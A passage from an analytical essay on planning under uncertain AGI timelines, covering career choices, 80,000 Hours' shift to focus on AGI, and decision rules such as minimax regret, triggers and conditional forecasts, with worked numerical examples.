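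The adviser thinks this overstates the downside of a doctorate, because doctoral students do research as well as learn. A doctorate is often more like a junior research job than six more years of school, although American programmes may begin with a year or two of classes.

Suppose that in January 2027 a student could either start a safety job or begin a six-year doctorate, during which they would produce half as much useful research as in the job. On either path, they work until AGI arrives or the end of 2046. The table shows how productive the student must be from 2033 onwards if they do the doctorate, as a multiple of how productive they would have been in the job, for the two paths to be equally good.

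| | No AGI before 2047 | Funder's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A year's work is equally useful whenever it happens | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total effort in the field grows by 15% a year, making each year's work 13% less useful than the last | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The possibility of AGI raises the bar by about a fifth in the first row and two-fifths in the second. A reader of the adviser's post similarly argued that shorter timelines should raise the "personal fit bar" for doctorates, even if fit remains important.

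Differences between students can easily be larger than this. Some research careers practically require a doctorate, but a programmer who already has an offer from a good safety team might gain almost nothing from one. The adviser also warns that doctorates can be emotionally hard, that the supervisor matters a great deal, and that universities often cannot work on the most advanced AI models, which are the most likely to matter if AGI is close.

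In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in May 2026, Todd, who co-founded the charity, suggests focusing on the scenario where you can help most. The three scenarios are AGI by about 2030, a somewhat slower path in which AI automates its own research in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. A student who has just started college can do little about AGI arriving by 2030, but after ten years of rising through government, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

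Whether the gain in ability is worth waiting for depends on which of Todd's figures is right. The funder's distribution gives a 35% chance that AGI will not have arrived after ten years. If the field's total effort also grows by 15% a year, each unit of work will then be worth about a quarter of what it is now. A year of work at the end of 2036 is therefore worth 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.09 of a year's work today, before counting any gain in ability. A tenfold gain raises that to 0.9, slightly less than the value of working now, and a hundredfold gain raises it to 9.

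Todd says the best year for someone's impact depends on how their rising ability compares with the falling leverage of work on AI. It comes when their percentage gain in ability no longer exceeds the combined percentage loss from falling leverage and the risk of being too late. For most young people, Todd expects that year to come somewhat after the earliest plausible date for AGI.

Todd describes people who moved into AI safety within months by reading the main arguments, talking to staff at organisations they wanted to join, and applying for jobs and short fellowships. The student could do the same while applying for doctorates, then decide once there are real offers to compare. Someone who starts a doctorate can leave if AGI begins to look closer, though a good job may no longer be available by then.

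### A senior official

A senior official who oversees AI companies has less reason to wait. If another ten years would make the official only 1.5 times as effective, a year of work in 2036 would be worth about 13% as much as a year of work now. Todd likewise advises established people to focus on scenarios where AGI arrives early, since they have less career capital left to gain.

The official still needs to start some slow projects. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord extends his volcano comparison to a town that might face an eruption within a year or not for ten. One year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town makes only the plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, the town will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks.

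An official might, for example, work on a procedure for responding to a dangerous AI model, to be ready by the end of 2027, or an inspection system for an international agreement, to be ready by the end of 2031.

The official's time in office also matters. Suppose the official will leave in January 2029 and a successor has a 50% chance of continuing the inspection project. Under the funder's distribution, the project then keeps 30% of its value instead of 60%, and has to be three times as good as the emergency procedure. Writing the project into law or assigning it to permanent staff could recover much of the lost value.

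### 80,000 Hours' change of strategy

Career advisers have a lead time too, because the people they advise may need years to change jobs and become useful. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. One of the main reasons it gave was that AGI by 2030 was plausible (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*).

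Bowerman cites the Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI systems, the views of people inside leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis. The Metaculus forecast was weak support because 80,000 Hours itself has criticised the definition it uses. The case also rested on the charity's ranking of AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and on its belief that people could still influence laws and norms that would soon be harder to change.

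The charity kept its older advice online but stopped producing most new material on subjects that would not help with AGI. It also suggested that other organisations consider work that produces results sooner. It still decided to publish its career guide as a book, partly because the text was nearly ready. This was consistent with short timelines because the remaining lead time is what matters, and the book came out the following year.

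The announcement drew several objections from readers:

- Some wanted a separate organisation for AGI, so that the original could keep advising on many causes. Thirteen years of trust and experience would be hard for a new group to replace.
- One reader who works full-time on AI thought that a central organisation should not commit itself to a single cause. Timelines had become shorter, but it was less obvious that the case for AGI as a threat to human survival had become stronger.
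- Organisers of university groups said they would find it harder to send students who had not yet chosen a cause to 80,000 Hours for advice.

Staff replied that the charity had limited time and money and that its website did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. They agreed that work on pandemics and nuclear weapons remained important and accepted that the new focus might shrink their audience. One commenter added that students were better off knowing the charity's real views than getting a false impression of openness. The organisers' objection is still reasonable, because frank advice about AI does not help someone choose between other causes.

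The charity's timelines have since moved in both directions. According to a note on 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the page referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI "within the next decade". The charity had come to think AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner, but says it chose conservative wording so that the document would not date quickly. By August, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) was describing evidence of faster progress that had accumulated since the charity's video on why experts' timelines had grown longer.

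The charity kept its focus on AGI throughout. That is reasonable if none of these revisions came near the point where another strategy would be better, but the charity has not published where that point lies. In 2025 it promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but gave only general examples.

Timelines may have more influence on whom 80,000 Hours should advise. In its 2026 strategy, it notes that older people can often contribute sooner. Its one-to-one advice and recruitment services try to reach people aged 18 to 45, but its website mostly targets the younger end of that range. On the funder's distribution, a young reader who needs ten years to become influential has a 35% chance of getting there before AGI.

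## Planning when the probabilities are not trusted

The hypothetical funder has used its probabilities to choose grants, divide money between periods and decide how fast to spend. Some analysts think AGI probabilities are too poorly supported to guide these decisions. They think a planner should instead look for actions that turn out reasonably well whenever AGI arrives.

Sarma and colleagues give several reasons in their RAND study not to trust AGI probabilities. No AGI forecast has yet been confirmed, and skill at precise, short-term questions, such as whether AI will score above 90% on a certain test next year, may not carry over to a vague event many years away. No data show how much weight AI researchers deserve compared with superforecasters. Few models forecast AGI from computing power, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

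More data might not settle disagreements about AGI timelines. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as evidence.

They see some value in forecasting. They treat trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, as robust signals, but specific dates as weak ones. They advise planners to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and AI planners could likewise prepare for futures that are plausible, highly consequential and neglected in current planning.

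AGI forecasts lack a long track record. This is a good reason not to trust small differences between AGI probabilities, but a weaker reason to ignore large ones, such as 5% versus 50%.

### Starting from the plan

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning under "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. AGI timelines fit both parts of the definition.

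Planners usually make a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert and colleagues start with a plan instead, test it on a computer under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They can then ask what someone would have to believe to choose a different plan.

A water agency in Southern California used the method to check a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose that high only in futures where rainfall declined, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Reviewing the same plan every five years, and correcting it if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, reduced the number of these high-cost futures to about 30.

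AI safety planners can use the same procedure but should expect less from it. The agency could simulate its water supply, but nobody has a tested model of how a grant made in 2027 affects the arrival of AGI. A review every five years would also be far too slow for a funder that sees a 30% chance of AGI within three years.

### Choosing the smallest regret

In decision theory, the regret of a plan in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that scenario. Without using probabilities, a planner can find each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the plan for which it is smallest.

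*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, with the result its title describes. Gan uses the rule to choose how much safety research an AI company should commit to when nobody knows how productive that research will be. Gan tests each commitment under 13 sets of assumptions and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

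Suppose the hypothetical funder must choose one of three plans that cost the same. A rapid-response team would advise companies and officials about today's most dangerous models. A testing centre would hire staff and develop methods for evaluating any kind of AI. A training programme would prepare students for careers that begin in the 2030s. The table shows how many units of good each plan does in each period.

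| Plan | AGI by the end of 2029 (30%) | 2030–2036 (35%) | Later or never (35%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid-response team | 24 | 2 | 1 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Testing centre | 16 | 6 | 3 | 7.95 | 8 |
| Training programme | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6.90 | 22 |

The team has the highest expected value, but the centre has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not the best plan for any period. The centre falls furthest behind if AGI arrives early, when it does 8 units less good than the team. The team falls furthest behind if AGI arrives in 2030–2036, when it does 10 units less good than the training programme.

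Because this rule ignores probabilities, a funder that was 90% sure of early arrival would still choose the centre, giving up about a third of the expected value it could have had by choosing the team.

The result also depends on which plans are on the list. If nobody had proposed the training programme, the team's largest regret would have been 4 and the funder would have chosen the team. It seems odd that the choice between two plans should depend on a third that the funder was never going to choose.

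### Changing course at a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a change of plan. Suppose the team and the training programme each cost the same amount every year from 2027 to 2032. The funder could pay for the team until the end of 2029 and, if AGI has not arrived, spend the other half of the money on the training programme. This plan still does 24 units of good if AGI arrives early. Suppose the programme does 5 units in 2030–2036 and 3 later, because it starts late with half the money.

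The expected value is then 0.30 × 24 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 3 = 10.0, and the largest regret is 7. The plan beats all three fixed plans on both measures, so the funder no longer has to decide which measure to use.

Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting plans that assume long timelines when AI either completes software projects lasting several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers are harder to observe than a calendar date. The word "substantially" is open to interpretation, so two careful readers of METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic could disagree about whether AI had passed the second threshold. A funder that adopts this second trigger should therefore name the measure it will use and who will judge.

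Some policies don't need a trigger. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and train experts continuously, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is wasteful.

They also warn against having triggers set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its importance when AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

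*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans with a public authority. The plans would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could lose a bond if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, since fixed triggers limit managers' freedom and expose the trade-offs they are making. Badly chosen triggers also lead to false alarms, which damage credibility, and missed alarms, which let harm build up.

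Governments have mostly kept their options open. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that the European Union can change its list of high-risk AI uses, but that it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate everything.

A funder can combine the two approaches by committing to a review and a default action. For example, its board could promise to meet within two weeks of the trigger and to move $5 million to emergency grants unless it decides otherwise at the meeting. Without a default, a divided board could do nothing.

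### Does preparing too late cost more than preparing too early?

Many people who distrust the probabilities still want to prepare for early AGI because they think preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s will have acquired its experts and testing systems earlier than necessary, but they will still have been useful.

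Kolt and colleagues add that waiting for better information can make action come too late to work. For example, closing borders does most to stop a pandemic at the beginning, when officials know least about the disease. If they wait to learn more, the disease may spread too far to contain.

However, money and staff devoted to AGI are not available for present problems. Premature regulation also has drawbacks. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can, and barriers to openly released models could leave power with a few companies. Badly written limits might also block defensive uses of AI or discourage useful research. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, whereas a disaster that a government failed to prepare for is obvious.

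The argument about lopsided costs can justify almost any spending if the assumed loss is large enough. If being unprepared would cost 20 times as much as preparing, preparation that would prevent the whole loss is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 5%. If the loss is assumed to be a million times the cost of preparing, any chance above one in a million is enough. The argument lowers the probability at which a planner should act, but the planner still has to judge whether the real probability is above that threshold.

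Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different actions in mind. The case for early preparation is strongest for building capacity, such as a testing centre, and weakest for restrictions, because an unnecessary centre wastes its budget while an unnecessary restriction can do harm for as long as it is in force. Some restrictions are easy to remove, as when President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act will be much harder to amend, although officials can update parts of it.

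It therefore makes sense to build capacity early and to give early restrictions an expiry date. Sarma and colleagues similarly prioritize technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking AI trends, and forums for international coordination, and they expect all four to be useful on any timeline.

But a project that is useful on any timeline may still not be worth funding. Suppose the money for the testing centre would do 17 units of good if spent on preventing malaria, regardless of when AGI arrives. The malaria grant would then be better than the centre in all three periods, and a planner who compares only AI projects will miss this.

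### The probabilities hidden in the scenarios

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether robust planning avoids using probabilities. They take seriously its main concern that a plan may be best under someone's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. But anyone looking for a plan that does well in most futures needs a way to count futures, and counting each one equally seems to amount to giving each the same probability.

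The way the funder divides the future into scenarios can change which plan it should choose under the rule, even if nothing about AI or the plans changes. Suppose it had used only two scenarios, before and after the end of 2029, and averaged the figures for the two later periods. The team, the centre and the programme would then do 1.5, 4.5 and 9 units of good in the later scenario, and their largest regrets would be 7.5, 8 and 22. Under the rule, the funder would now choose the team instead of the centre.

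The climate study also considers minimising the average regret instead of the largest. If all scenarios count equally, the plan with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average value. The planner is then implicitly assigning the scenarios equal probabilities and maximising expected value.

Planners also judge probability when they leave scenarios out. They do not prepare for AGI arriving next week, for example, because it is so unlikely. Sarma and colleagues advise that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, but a date could count as plausible at 1% or only at 20%, and the two standards would lead to very different policies. If a planner calls a scenario plausible without stating the figure, other people may not notice that they disagree with it, and so may not challenge it.

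Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial defence. When the evidence is poor, the reasonable response may be to hold a set of probability distributions without believing that any of them is correct. The number of distributions that support a plan would then not represent the probability that one of them is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive the defence is, and it does not help a planner who counts arrival dates directly, because only one of those dates can be correct.

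The most practical answer is to use a range. Suppose the funder will say only that the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is between 10% and 60%, with the rest divided equally between the two later periods. Its best two options are then the plan that switches at the end of 2029 and the full training programme:

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | Switch at the end of 2029 | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
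| 10% | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 19% | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 16.0 | 4.8 |

As with the quick and slow grants, the funder only has to decide whether the chance is above the flip point, here about 19%. Lempert and colleagues also recommend working backwards in this way. Of the three groups of outside forecasts the funder collected, the early and middle groups put the chance above that level and the LEAP experts put it below. People who distrust exact probabilities can still debate whether the chance is above or below it.

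### Convenient dates and endless waiting

In the Forethought essay, Ord expects many government ministers to make the mistake of planning around whichever credible date suits them. Scenario planning gives some protection because it requires a plan for the unwelcome dates too, but it gives much less if the minister also chooses the scenarios.

Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude emergency measures will be left. Sarma and colleagues likewise say that experts may keep disagreeing until AGI arrives or clearly fails to. They admit that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years, as some company leaders expect, so they advise starting now with whatever can be done quickly.

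A plan that waits for a trigger can start too late. Suppose a funder plans to create an emergency team once AI does most AI research, and the team would need 12 months to become useful. If the point of no return might come six months after the trigger, the funder has to start at least six months before the trigger. It could hire a small core team now and expand it when the trigger occurs.

### Forecasts that change what happens

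Unlike predictions about a volcano, predictions about AI can affect what they predict, because AI developers, investors and governments take notice of them. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices, whose predictions can influence real prices and so affect later predictions.

Sarma and colleagues discuss Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then used it as its baseline for planning, and companies feared falling behind. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared forecast also helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans.

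A forecast of early AGI could speed up its arrival by attracting money and researchers. A company could also use it to justify racing to build AGI before a less careful rival does, and a government to justify relaxing safety rules. But the same forecast might lead to regulation that delays AGI, or to more safety research that makes it less dangerous. A forecast of late AGI could reduce investment but also encourage complacency about the risks.

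Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would be 20% if the published forecast were zero. Suppose also that every three percentage points added to the forecast attract enough investment to raise the real chance by one point. A forecast of 30% would then be accurate, because it would raise the real chance by 10 points, to 30%. A forecast of 60% would raise the real chance to only 40%.

Now suppose governments react more strongly than investors. The real chance starts at 40% and falls by one point for each three points in the published forecast. A forecast of 30% would again be accurate, but a forecast of 60% would lower the real chance to 20%. If 2029 then passed without AGI, the forecaster would look badly wrong, even though the warning might be why AGI had not arrived.

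Nobody knows how strong these reactions are, or whether on balance they bring AGI closer. A funder with $100 million that keeps its estimate private can probably ignore its own influence, but it still has to consider how famous forecasts affect the evidence it uses. Sarma and colleagues count investment as a robust signal because it reflects what the industry believes, but investors read AGI forecasts too. Anyone who treats a forecast and the investment it inspired as two separate reasons to expect AGI soon is counting some of the same evidence twice.

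Forecasters whose work reaches ministers or investors also have to account for how those readers might respond. They can do this by publishing conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 if investment keeps growing and the chance if governments require a licence for the largest AI systems. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts because officials cannot tell from a single probability whether anything they do would change it.

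Forecasters should not adjust their numbers to provoke a reaction, since readers who found out would have good reason to distrust the next forecast. If they fear that an honest figure will encourage a race, they can publish it with advice on how to respond, or show it only to the people who need it. They can also write down the reaction they expect before publishing, and check a year later whether it happened.
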